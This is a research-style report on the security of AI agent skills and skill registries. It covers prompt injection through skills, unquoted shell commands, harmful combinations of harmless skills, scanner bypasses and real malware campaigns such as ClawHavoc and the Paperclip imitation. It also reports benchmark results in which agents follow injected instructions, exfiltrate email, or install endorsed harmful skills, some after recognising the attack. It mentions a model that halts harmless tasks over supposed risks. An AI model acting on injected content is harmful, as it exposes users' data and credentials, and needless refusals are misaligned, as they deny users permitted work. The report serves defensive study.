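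A travel-booking skill on ClawHub has a script that puts unchecked arguments into shell commands in nine places. A reviewer would rightly want these fixed, but fixing them would not have stopped the attack in the live runs, because the commands documented in SKILL.md bypass that script and the agent's shell acted on the attacker's text before any of the skill's code ran.

### Would a current model do the same?

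GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, so the 48.5% rate may not apply to modern agents. A shell treats an unprotected "&" the same way whichever model wrote the command, but a better model might quote the text properly, recognise it as an attack or refuse to pass it on.

A pilot study of 18 skills showed signs of this. GPT-4o-mini reworded ordinary phrases such as city names, which broke the attack, but it copied web addresses and dates exactly. An explicit instruction to leave the text unchanged stopped the rewording. The larger GPT-4o refused recognisable code even with that instruction. Neither model reliably caught attacks that looked like normal arguments.

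Newer tests cover related attacks. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, gave 19 models the same simple agent, which does everything through shell commands, and hid malicious instructions in the files and output it read. They scored the attacks in two ways, with a language model as judge and with automatic checks for concrete traces such as a changed file:

| Model | Success according to the judge | Success according to the checks |
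|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |

Most of these models did better than GPT-4o-mini, but the Gemini model did worse despite being newer. GPT-5 often followed the injected instructions as part of the job and also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

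The program around the model also affects whether an attack works. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same models, only 22.4% worked again. Some of that drop would probably have occurred in the original agent too, since an attack that works once may fail the next time.

Mecca and colleagues tested a situation closer to the one Li and colleagues studied. They left five popular skills with weaknesses unchanged and put their attacks only in outside content, such as web pages and support tickets. They tried each skill with six models from mid-2026, and 13 of the 30 attacks worked. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted all five attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash each failed once, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed three times, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each failed four times.

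The type of flaw also mattered. One of the five skills put an unchecked value into a shell command, the most common type of flaw among the 315 on ClawHub, and every model handled it safely. The attack that worked on the most models, five of six, used a skill that forwarded a login credential to another company. Many skills normally pass data to outside services, so this attack probably looked much less suspicious than a stray command. As in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, some models recognised an attack and still carried it out. This happened with two skills, even though every model had described the danger in them.

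Real attackers have had less success with good models. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 injection attempts from public GitHub pages and replayed them against five models with simulated tools. Four models never complied, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, complied in eight cases. A determined attacker could adapt the wording of such attempts to a particular agent.

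None of these tests repeated the paired control, so they don't show how often a current model would let an attack through its own shell. The strongest models would probably do much better than 48.5%, but many agents run on cheaper models, whose results are not reassuring.

### Risk that is in no skill's files

The agent's own software can have other flaws. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, searched 11 open-source agents for paths that could let a skill's text reach a sensitive operation without adequate checks. They verified 104 vulnerabilities by running attacks, and 49 of these allowed command injection. *ASTELD* (2026) lists a published CVE in which special shell syntax inside quotation marks could bypass an agent's list of permitted commands on macOS.

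The 104 attacks aren't comparable with the 97 on ClawHub skills because Wang, Zhang and colleagues assumed a malicious skill author, counted each path through an agent's code separately and used only DeepSeek V4 Flash. They also tested whether the way agents load skills helped the attacks succeed. When they pasted the same instructions into an ordinary user message, only 33 of the 104 attacks worked. Some of the agents instruct the model to find a matching skill and follow it, which gives a stranger's text more influence than it would have in a user message.

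Harmless skills use these vulnerable paths too. The researchers ran 633 real skills on compatible agents, and 25.1% of the 2,963 runs followed one of the paths. Those skills weren't necessarily malicious or badly written. A scanner that read their files would have no reason to report them, because the missing check belongs in the agent.

Responsibility for repairs is divided in the same way. Each of the 315 flawed scripts would need a fix from its own author, and few skill authors have shown much interest in such maintenance. An agent's maker could close most of the agent-shell route for every skill at once by having the agent start programs without a shell.

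## How can components that are safe alone cause harm together?

Gandhi and colleagues describe two skills by different authors that use the same cache folder for temporary files. A backup skill copies the user's login keys and cloud credentials into a recovery archive, which it saves in that folder. A debugging skill uploads recent files from the folder to a public website for sharing pasted text, so that they can be used in a support request. Its author assumed that the folder would hold only diagnostic files. Each skill does a legitimate job, but an agent that runs the first and then the second publishes the user's credentials.

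In this scenario, an attacker writes a web page that instructs the agent to run the two skills in that order, and doesn't have to change either skill. A user might also publish the archive by accident if they made a backup in the morning and asked for help with a bug in the afternoon.

Composition risk is the risk of harm when an agent combines components that are acceptable on their own. A dependency graph like the ones SkillDepAnalyzer builds would not reveal this risk between two skills that don't mention each other. No component has to be malicious, whereas in Invariant Labs' experiment a malicious tool description redirected email.

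The general problem predates AI agents. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 result by McCullough on noninterference, the property that secret activity in a system has no effect on what outsiders can observe. McCullough showed that two systems with this property can lose it when they are connected. Researchers later found similar leaks between Android apps, although the operating system passes messages between apps according to fixed rules, while a language model decides what to pass between skills.

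### The risk of a path

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) represents the skills available to an agent as points in a graph. An arrow runs from one skill to another if the first skill's output or side effects can influence the second skill's input, the agent's decision to use the second skill, or the agent's judgement of it. The arrows depend on the task. For example, a skill that lists files connects to a skill that writes reports only when someone asks for a report on those files.

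A path is a sequence of skills that the arrows connect. Its risk in a given task is

r = a × q

where a is the chance that the agent takes the path and q is the chance that the path then does harm. If an agent ran the backup skill and then the debugging skill in one task out of 100, and one in ten of those runs exposed a credential, r would be 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Different precautions affect different factors. Better resistance to prompt injection lowers a, while a rule against uploading archives lowers q.

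The number of paths grows much faster than the number of skills. Order matters, since the backup has to come first, so n skills form n × (n − 1) ordered pairs. If there are N paths with an average risk of r, the chance that at least one of them does harm is roughly

R = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Here 1 − r is the chance that one path does no harm, and multiplying it by itself N times gives the chance that none does. With r = 0.001, the formula gives these results for paths of two skills:

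| Installed skills | Ordered pairs | Chance that at least one does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 90 | 8.6% |
| 20 | 380 | 31.6% |
| 50 | 2,450 | 91.4% |

These percentages are illustrative, because the value of r is invented and the multiplication treats the paths as independent. Real paths share skills and a model, and a model that ignores an injected instruction on one path will probably ignore it on others. With 20 skills, the chance of harm would be 0.1% if all 380 paths did harm in exactly the same tasks, and 38% if no two ever did harm in the same task. Xie and colleagues call the formula a "risk-accounting approximation" and do not claim that real failures are independent.

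The average also doesn't show which pairs are dangerous. Most pairs of skills probably have nothing dangerous to pass to each other, so installing ten more harmless skills might add almost no risk. But the formula does show how much a skill-by-skill review misses, since reviewing 20 skills individually checks none of their 380 ordered pairs.

### How SCR-Bench tests agents

To measure the risk, Xie and colleagues built SCR-Bench, a set of sandbox tests covering three mechanisms. In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. In trust transfer, one skill's endorsement makes a later action look safe. In authorization confusion, the agent treats advice as permission.

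The sandbox contains mock files, services and approval systems. A run counts as harmful only if the agent does something with a recorded effect, such as installing a harmful skill or approving a risky request. Describing the action doesn't count. The harm rates combine a and q, so they don't show whether a model with a low rate avoided the path or took it without doing harm.

### Capability flow

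The capability-flow test has 150 cases, in areas such as access permissions, device control and scheduled tasks. Each case pairs a skill that can only look things up with a skill that can change something. For example, one might list files and the other change who can open them. A run counts as harmful only if the second skill acts on the target that the first one found.

Xie and colleagues tried each case five times per condition with nine models. The harmful outcome never occurred when the agent had neither skill or only the first. With only the second, it occurred in 1.4% of runs on average. With both skills, the average was 33.6% when the task was worded neutrally and 35.9% when the prompt explicitly told the agent to find a target with one skill and act on it with the other.

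The low rates for single skills are less informative than they look, because the definition of success practically requires both skills. It is more interesting that, on average, the agents connected the two skills nearly as often under the neutral prompt as under the explicit one, which told them to. It is also unclear what counts as harm under the explicit prompt, since an agent that finds a target and acts on it has done what it was told. Xie and colleagues included that condition mainly to check that the chain could run at all.

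Few of the models had rates near the 33.6% average. With the neutral prompt, the rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, and three of the nine models were below 5%. Both Claude models had slightly lower rates with two skills than with the second skill alone, so this test gives no evidence that the combination made them more dangerous.

### Trust transfer

Suppose the developer in the sales-report example asks the agent to install another skill, and a security-review skill reports that the new one is safe. The trust-transfer test measures how much such a report affects the agent. In 401 trials for each of five models, the agent could install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. The researchers compared trials with and without an endorsement from a review skill.

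The agents installed the harmful skill in an average of 1.10% of trials without the endorsement and 83.89% with it. Four of the five models installed the endorsed skill in more than 96% of trials. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, installed it in 25.19% of trials, up from none without the endorsement.

This is by far the largest effect in SCR-Bench, but it fits the idea of safe components causing harm together less well than the backup example does. The skill that the agent installs is harmful on its own, so a good enough scanner could catch it without checking combinations of skills. The review skill takes no harmful action itself, but its endorsement is wrong, so it is safe only in a limited sense. An agent that trusts a security review is also using the review as intended.

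Combining components can turn one component's mistake into another component's action. Such mistakes will happen, since real scanners often pass skills that deserve a closer look. It's less clear how an agent should respond. SCR-Bench has no condition where an honest reviewer endorses a safe skill, so Claude Opus 4.6's lower rate could reflect better judgement or a general reluctance to install things.

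### Authorization confusion

In the third test, an agent decides whether to approve a risky request in an area such as privacy, finance or human resources. Xie and colleagues tested ten models on 118 cases and varied what the agent had read before it decided. They reported results for the condition with plain findings on only 52 of the cases, because the rest did not meet their stricter standard for testing it.

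| What the agent had read | Risky approvals, all 118 cases | Risky approvals, 52 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 15.7% | 14.6% |
| A related task description, with no advisory skill | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| Plain findings from an advisory skill | Not reported | 18.4% |
| A stronger assessment from an advisory skill, without formal approval | 34.0% | 39.6% |

Risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0% of requests, an increase of 11.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports this as a relative increase of 71.8%. The stronger assessment raised the rate by 18.2 points over unrelated text, a relative increase of 116%.

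The 71.8% is also a poor measure of composition risk, because no skill gives any advice in that condition. It shows that agents approve risky requests more often when they have read something relevant to the decision. A better estimate of what an advisory skill adds comes from comparing the stronger assessment with the task description, which gives a difference of about 7 points across all 118 cases and 4.5 points in the smaller set.

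After reading plain findings, by contrast, all ten models approved fewer risky requests than after reading only the task description. A skill that reports only facts may therefore make an agent more careful, while one that outputs "this request appears documented" may lead the agent to treat the request as approved. Both skills are advisory and cannot approve anything, and neither contains much that a scanner would flag.

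### Is the risk in the skills, the model or the pairing?

The results for individual models show how little the skills alone determine:

| Model | Capability flow, neutral prompt | Trust transfer, with endorsement | Authorization confusion, unrelated text → stronger assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | Not tested | 26.9% → 43.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% → 47.3% |
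| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | Not tested | 2.9% → 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% → 35.0% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | Not tested | 20.1% → 52.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | Not tested | 10.5% → 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% → 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% → 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% → 13.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | Not tested | Not tested | 47.3% → 88.4% |

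The same pairs of skills led to harm almost every time with one model and never with another, so a registry that examined only the skills could not have predicted either result. The models also can't be simply ranked from safe to unsafe, because Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result on capability flow but installed the harmful skill in every trial that included an endorsement.

Wang, Qian and colleagues tested the model's role more directly by giving nine models the same pairs of skills and the same explicit request to download a script and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight of nine, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. The other six models had no tools, so the researchers recorded only whether their answers complied. Their compliance ranged from one out of nine to nine out of nine.

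Wang, Qian and colleagues then kept the request fixed and changed which skills those six models could see. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with two unrelated skills and 11 of 18 with the pair that supposedly made the attack possible. They conclude that a combination of skills determines which actions are possible, but whether those actions happen depends on the model.

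However, this control doesn't rule out that combinations matter. The request spelled out the harmful action, so the models didn't have to discover how the skills could work together. Many agents can also download and run a script through the shell without any skills. A pair of skills matters more when it gives the agent access it would otherwise lack, such as a login to someone's mailbox.

Other experiments found that the choice of skills does matter. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models harmful requests, with and without harmless skills for similar tasks. With skills, the share of runs containing an unsafe action rose by 10.3 percentage points on average, and it rose in all 15 combinations of model and test set. In one case, an agent that had refused to microwave a mobile phone did so after receiving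 general guidance on household tasks.

Skills chosen to match the request produced unsafe actions in 53.4% of runs, compared with 43.4% for randomly chosen skills and 39.1% for unrelated text of the same length. Multi-step instructions probably help an agent more with these tasks than with a request to run a single script, which may explain why this result differs from the one Wang, Qian and colleagues found. The experiment used harmful user requests and didn't isolate interactions between skills, so it supports only the narrower point that a skill's content can change what a model does.

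Zhang and colleagues also found that counting only completed harm can miss unsafe behavior. They compared individual runs with and without skills, and 50 of the 151 runs that were safe without skills became unsafe with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent did something unsafe but never achieved the harmful goal. SCR-Bench's capability-flow test would not count a partly completed chain.

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that two unmodified public skills can together produce a harmful result under a harmless prompt. This happened in 17.0% of tests when the skills had complementary functions and in 3.1% when they were paired at random.

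These results suggest that the risk depends on the particular combination of skills and model. The skills supply the access and the information that passes between them, and the model may combine them, stop or ask. This description omits the program that runs the agent, which later tests also varied.

### Later tests with real skills and newer models

SCR-Bench's exact rates may not apply to agents in use today. Most of the models it tested have successors, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated environment leaves out runtime policies and the variety of real registries. Real approval prompts might stop some of the harmful runs, but a messier collection of skills might create paths to harm that the benchmark doesn't contain. Gandhi and colleagues later used SCR-Bench to test a scanner, but that test doesn't measure how newer agents behave.

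The closest later test, in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), ran 612 chains of real ClawHub skills. The skills had passed the registry's checks, but the paper's detector had identified the chains as dangerous. As in the tests of vulnerable ClawHub skills, the attacker controlled only outside content that the agent would read. The user's request called only for the first skill in the chain. An attack succeeded if the agent read the attacker's content and then carried out the harmful action with a later skill.

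In one example, a user asked an agent to check the inbox and "handle what's needed". The agent had one skill that could read email and another that could send it. The inbox held a message from the finance chief with confidential contract amounts, and a phishing email asking for the audit-related messages. The agent sent the information to the attacker. The phishing email named the sending skill, so this attacker knew what the user had installed.

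The success rate varied with both the model and the framework that ran the agent:

| Framework | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.5 was the most vulnerable of the three models on OpenCode and the least vulnerable on OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern. Li, Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lower overall rate to a gateway that handles some skill calls and to protection for certain network requests. That explanation doesn't account for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had its worst result on OpenClaw. A model's result in one framework may not hold in another.

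The average across all nine combinations was 79.2%. This isn't comparable with the 33.6% in SCR-Bench's capability-flow test, because the detector had already selected the 612 chains, the attacker supplied content designed to trigger them, and the researchers counted a chain as exploitable if either of two attempts worked. The result is still good evidence that composition risk isn't an artefact of mock skills, because nearly half of the chains worked with all three models in a given framework.

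The closest evidence for newer models comes from agents that operate a computer through its screens. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks where the harm is apparent only when they combine information from different screens, just as the danger of the backup archive is apparent only when the two skills are considered together. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action, and in 90.3% of runs it stopped and named the risk. GPT-6.1 took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs at its low reasoning setting and 0.2% at its high setting.

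A model can have a low rate of harm partly because it fails at tasks in general. At the high setting, GPT-6.1 failed to finish 94.7% of the harmful tasks, but it also failed to finish 74.7% of the harmless versions, often because it kept returning to the same pages. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 78.4% of the harmless versions and stopped over a supposed risk in 16.0% of them, which may tempt users to switch to a less cautious agent. These models seem much better at connecting separate pieces of information than most of those in SCR-Bench, but *SEAM* doesn't test skills.

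## What does a registry listing guarantee, and for how long?

Suppose the report-writing skill's page showed a clean scan and a high install count when the developer chose it. The scan covered the files as they were on one date, and the count included every install under that name. Where the registry keeps the files and what happens when they change determine whether the scan or the count applies to the text the agent reads today.

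### Hosting files or linking to them

ClawHub stores the skills it lists and sends them to users. Most other skill registries link to GitHub repositories, so Holzbauer and colleagues describe them as discovery layers on top of GitHub. Linking makes a registry cheap to run, but an author can change, move or delete a skill without involving the registry. When the researchers tried to download the skills that three marketplaces listed in March 2026, 21,800 were no longer in the linked repositories, and 188 repositories had become private or required a login.

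| Registry | Where the files are | Who can get a listing | What the registry checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | On ClawHub | Anyone who logs in with a GitHub account | Every release, with an automatic audit |
| skills.sh | On GitHub | Anyone whose skill somebody installs | Listed skills, through audits by three security companies |
| SkillsMP | On GitHub | Anyone with a public skill file | No security review that researchers could find |
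| Official MCP Registry | On npm, PyPI or the maker's computers | Anyone who controls the account or web domain in the server's name | Control of that name |

### What each registry checks

ClawScan reviews every release of a ClawHub skill and gives the skill its final verdict. According to OpenClaw, it checks whether the skill discloses its powerful capabilities and whether they fit the stated purpose. A risky skill can therefore get a clean verdict if its author describes it honestly. ClawHub holds new uploads until a language model has reviewed them, and if the static scanner finds a malicious signature, ClawHub hides all of that publisher's skills.

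ClawHub also computes a fingerprint of each skill's files and looks it up in VirusTotal's database, as OpenClaw explained when it introduced the service. If VirusTotal doesn't know the files, ClawHub uploads them for scanning. At the launch, VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reported that a malicious verdict would block a skill, a suspicious one would add a warning, and active skills would be rescanned daily. ClawHub now treats the verdicts of VirusTotal's language model as advice, and they can't hide a skill on their own. Rescanning helps when analysts learn something new about old files, but it doesn't cover a web page that a skill reads later.

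Because ClawHub hosts the files, an installer can check that a download matches what the registry published, but this protects users only if the installer does it. GitLab's April advisory *ClawHub package downloads are not enforced with integrity verification* (2026) describes OpenClaw versions that could install plugins from ClawHub without this check.

Vercel, a cloud hosting company, runs skills.sh, a catalogue that lists skills without requiring their authors to submit them. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, the site adds a skill after somebody installs it with Vercel's command-line program and the program reports the install. A listing therefore means that at least one person has installed the skill, but nobody has to log in as its author.

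The security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk audit the skills listed on skills.sh. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the site hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and rankings, but anyone who opens such a skill's page directly sees only a warning before installation. Vercel's *About skills.sh* says that the site excludes a skill entirely if it fails every partner audit, which should be rare because scanners seldom agree. Vercel also tells users that it cannot guarantee the quality or security of every listed skill.

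SkillsMP indexes public skill files from GitHub and organises them by keyword, creator and repository. Liu and colleagues found no central vetting there in January 2026, and Yang and colleagues later recorded no scanners. A listing shows little more than that the file was on GitHub when the index last updated.

The official MCP Registry stores descriptions of servers, while their code is hosted elsewhere. Under the rules it launched with in 2025, a publisher has to prove control of the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. The registry left scanning for malicious code to package registries such as npm and to other catalogues that reuse its listings. Its check can link a listing to an account or domain, but it doesn't show that the server is safe or even that it starts. Afsar's random sample of listed servers included some that did not start.

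### Shared names and lookalike publishers

A skill's name is a poor way to identify it. In the collection that Jia and colleagues studied, 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other. Of the shared names, 88.76% appear in more than one repository and 99.31% belong to files with different contents. If the report-writing skill referred to a charting skill only by the name "charting", the agent might find several. Descriptions don't reliably distinguish skills either, because 25.88% of skills share theirs with another skill.

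Jia and colleagues compared fingerprints of the files, and changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, so the 99.31% figure can include names whose skills are nearly identical. Many skills with the same name are probably edited copies of one another, but a reviewer who approved one copy still can't assume that the approval applies to another.

Attackers can also choose names that users will mistake for familiar ones. The security company Koi (2026) found 29 malicious skills on ClawHub whose names imitated the registry's own command-line tool, some with a doubled letter and others with a random ending.

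Proof that a publisher controls an account gives limited protection against impersonation. It can stop a stranger from publishing under a company's real account name, but the stranger can open an account with a similar name and prove control of that. The check helps only users who know which account belongs to the company.

### Copies that lose their history

*SkillClone*, now titled *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, measured how common edited copies are. Its detector splits each SKILL.md file into header, prose and code, compares each part with the same part of another file, and combines the results into a score. Comparing the parts separately helps detect copies in which an author rewrote one part and kept the others. In one pair, the second author had moved all 26 code blocks into other files but kept the original description and credit line.

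In a test on 300 labelled pairs, 95.2% of the copies the detector reported were real, and it found 92.7% of the real copies. The researchers then ran it on 137,470 skills with a stricter threshold. It found that 66.8% of the skills resembled at least one other closely enough to count as a copy, while only 14.6% were exact duplicates. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors.

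A match doesn't show who copied whom, or whether two authors reached similar text independently. The paper's estimate of only 56,043 distinct skills is also doubtful, because the method groups skills through chains of matches, and skills at opposite ends of a chain may have little in common. One group contains 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection.

Without a record of where a skill came from, mistakes can spread unchecked. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces an npm package name that a language model had invented. Authors copied skills containing the name, one translated them into Japanese, and eventually 237 GitHub repositories referred to the nonexistent package. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 and published an empty package, which soon received downloads. An attacker who had registered it first could have supplied code to everyone who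 followed the skills' instructions.

### Accounts and links that change hands

A stranger can also take control of a link to a real repository. When the owner of a GitHub account renames it, the old name may become available. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address for a while, but someone who registers the old name and recreates the repository can send those visitors different content. GitHub permanently reserves the names of repositories with enough downloads, but less popular ones remain exposed.

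Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories open to this kind of takeover. These were linked to 121 listed skills, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on another registry, SkillsDirectory. The skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The total could be higher, because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). They kept the abandoned account names reserved to protect users, and advised both registries to distribute files directly, as ClawHub does.

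Hosting a skill doesn't protect the links inside it. The security company AIR found 925 live skills that relied on dead links for instructions or dependencies, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*. AIR registered the addresses and says it gained control of about 134,000 agents. Sequoia has invested in AIR, which sells protection against such attacks, so the number of agents needs independent confirmation.

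### When the reviewed text is not the text that runs

A scan badge usually covers one version of a skill. For example, Socket's *stitch* (2026) records an audit from 23 April 2026 and the commit, or saved state of the repository, that it examined. If the author changes the skill the next day, the audit is still accurate about the old files, but a user who installs from the repository gets the new ones.

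A skill's effects can also change while its files stay the same, for example when it fetches unpinned packages or web pages. A scanner could then recheck every file and find no difference.

A registry that reviews each release, as ClawHub does, can catch changes to the files it hosts. It can't catch changes to outside web pages unless it also fetches them, and even then a page's owner might change it again an hour later. Pinning doesn't cover live web pages, and many skills need current information from the web.

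### From the Postmark imitation to ClawHavoc

The fake Postmark server, an npm package called postmark-mcp, became malicious through an ordinary update in September 2025, when version 1.0.16 added code that copied users' emails to the attacker. Earlier releases had worked as described, so anyone who reviewed one would have been right to find it harmless.

The ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026 relied on volume and plausible names instead. Its skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video downloaders and automatic updaters, and their instructions had the user install a supposed prerequisite that was in fact malware. The first counts came from security companies:

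| Count | Who reported it | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi | Early February | All malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub |
| 472 | SlowMist | February | Malicious skills that its own monitoring identified |
| 824 | Koi | 16 February | All malicious skills among more than 10,700 |
| 1,184 | Antiy | February | Malicious packages that had appeared on ClawHub at any time |

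The four counts cover different sets of skills, so they don't show the growth of a single campaign. Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 malicious skills it found to ClawHavoc because they used nearly identical tactics, and said the other six worked differently. Its later total also covers malicious skills in general. Antiy's count is higher partly because it includes packages that were no longer in the registry. In Koi's figures, the number of malicious skills more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share of ClawHub fell from 11.9% to about 7.7% as the registry grew.

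### AIR's test in June 2026

AIR, a company, tested whether a harmless skill could collect the usual signs of trust and then change its behaviour (The Hacker News, 2026). It wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, described as a way to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch, and submitted it to a repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared alongside stars that other people's work had earned. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

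The skill contained no setup instructions. It sent the agent to a web address that AIR controlled, which at first led to Google's documentation. Scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and skills.sh examined the skill's files and cleared them. After enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

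AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time. The skills.sh listing *brand-landingpage* (2026), which appears to be for the same skill, shows 27,500 installs. A figure of this size is therefore plausible for installs, but the listing doesn't show how many separate agents ran the script.

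There is better evidence for the method than for the number. Three weeks earlier, Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, according to The Hacker News. Its researchers kept adjusting their skills until they passed the scans, which a real attacker can also do.

A scanner can still flag a suspicious reference without following it. In April, Socket audited a different skill that was also presented as using an official Stitch tool. Socket warned that the package named in the skill didn't match Google's official one, and classified this as a supply chain risk rather than confirmed malware.

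### Skills that changed after people had installed them

In July 2026, an attacker carried out a similar switch with real malware. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from archived pages and repository histories. The attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name similar to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire repository into it, including several useful skills.

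The copied skills were clean when skills.sh first displayed installs for them on 5 July. On 11 July, the attacker added instructions to a setup document that led agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. By then, the skills had gained installs under the same names and were among the site's trending skills that day.

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. Agents opened the setup document only when they needed to install or start Paperclip, and several of the skills directed agents to the skill that used that document. A reviewer who read only the main file of one of those skills would have found no malicious command. The instructions also described the attacker's version as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents not to use the genuine package.

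The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, and security researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. But the skills remained available for 22 days after the attacker changed them. One campaign isn't enough to show how quickly each community usually finds malware, but the gap suggests researchers were watching PyPI much more closely than skills.

By 2 August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the group. Zenity Labs says that these aren't unique users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. The total probably counts many installations several times. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, which is what we would expect if most people installed the whole set. The counters for individual skills later approached 300,000, which may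 be closer to the number of times the set was installed. That figure could still include repeated installs by one person or automated system, and installs that never ran the malware.

Vercel ranks skills by install counts that its program collects from users who opt in, and removes duplicates every hour to limit artificial inflation. The attacker's skills were popular by this measure. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* describes automated reviews and fraud detection that involve a person only in rare cases. The malicious skills reached the trending list despite these defences.

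### What removal leaves behind

Registries have generally responded when researchers reported malicious skills. Maintainers removed all 157 that Liu and colleagues reported, 136 from SkillsMP and 21 from skills.rest. After Zenity's report, Vercel removed the listings and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the repositories, all within 12 hours. Removing the repositories matters because deleting a listing doesn't delete the files it links to.

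Neither step deletes a skill from a user's computer, so the agent can keep loading an installed copy after its registry page is gone. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users still had to remove the Paperclip imitations by hand. Deleting the skill's folder doesn't recover stolen keys, so Zenity advises users to replace their credentials unless they can be sure the malware never ran.

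Downloads of malware may continue after it is identified. PyPI recorded downloads of the attacker's two packages until 26 July, 13 days after researchers identified the first and six days after they identified the second. Some of those downloads may have come from researchers or automated copying services. At least eight confirmed malicious skills were still available on ClawHub when Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* was published.

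Copies in other repositories survive too. Jia and colleagues found copies of the clawhub1 skill in their June data, though it was already on Koi's list of malicious skills in February. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* identified 22 skills from three publisher accounts that ran ClawHavoc's malware. Deleting everything that resembled them would have been a mistake, because their closest matches shared the text of a legitimate skill that the attackers had copied, and only three of the matching links led to another copy of the malware.

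An attacker can also publish the same skill again. Snyk (2026) found malicious skills that had returned under new identifiers or authors. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) reports a larger operation, which peaked in April 2026 and used more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories posing as skills or MCP servers. These repositories appeared over 600 times across public registries and catalogues. Each catalogue that stores its own listing has to remove it separately.

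Most of the vulnerable skills that Li, Guo and colleagues found on ClawHub stayed listed for at least six months. ClawHub doesn't take reports about flaws in third-party skills through its own security process. OpenClaw's *Security* directs researchers to the skill's publisher instead, which is sensible when the publisher responds.

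## Can a set of installed skills be checked as a whole?

A registry that scans every release still examines one skill at a time, with no record of what else a user has installed. Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner that examines a new skill together with the ones already on the user's machine, and tested it on a benchmark and on real public skills.

### How the scanner builds its graph

The scanner records what each skill reads, writes, calls and sends. It gets this from scripts, code blocks in the instructions, declarations and prose, without running anything. It assigns high confidence to evidence from code and declarations, and low confidence to evidence from prose.

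It then draws an arrow from one skill to another if the first writes a file or environment variable that the second reads, or if the first calls the second by name.

Many hand-offs involve no shared file because the agent carries the information in its context. The scanner uses fixed rules to detect two kinds of these hand-offs. In a target hand-off, one skill finds something and another acts on it. The scanner recognises the first skill by words such as "scan" or "list" and by evidence that it returns names or paths. It recognises the second mainly by code that changes something. In a decision hand-off, one skill's verdict replaces a check that another skill's action would normally need.

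Next, a language model reads the skills and proposes arrows and labels that the fixed rules missed. The scanner accepts a proposal only if it refers to skills in the set, uses a predefined type and includes a justification. If the set is too large for one request, the model receives the new skill with its most likely partners, in batches.

Seven rules then search the graph, following paths of up to six arrows:

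| Rule | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | A path from a skill that reads sensitive data to one that sends data out |
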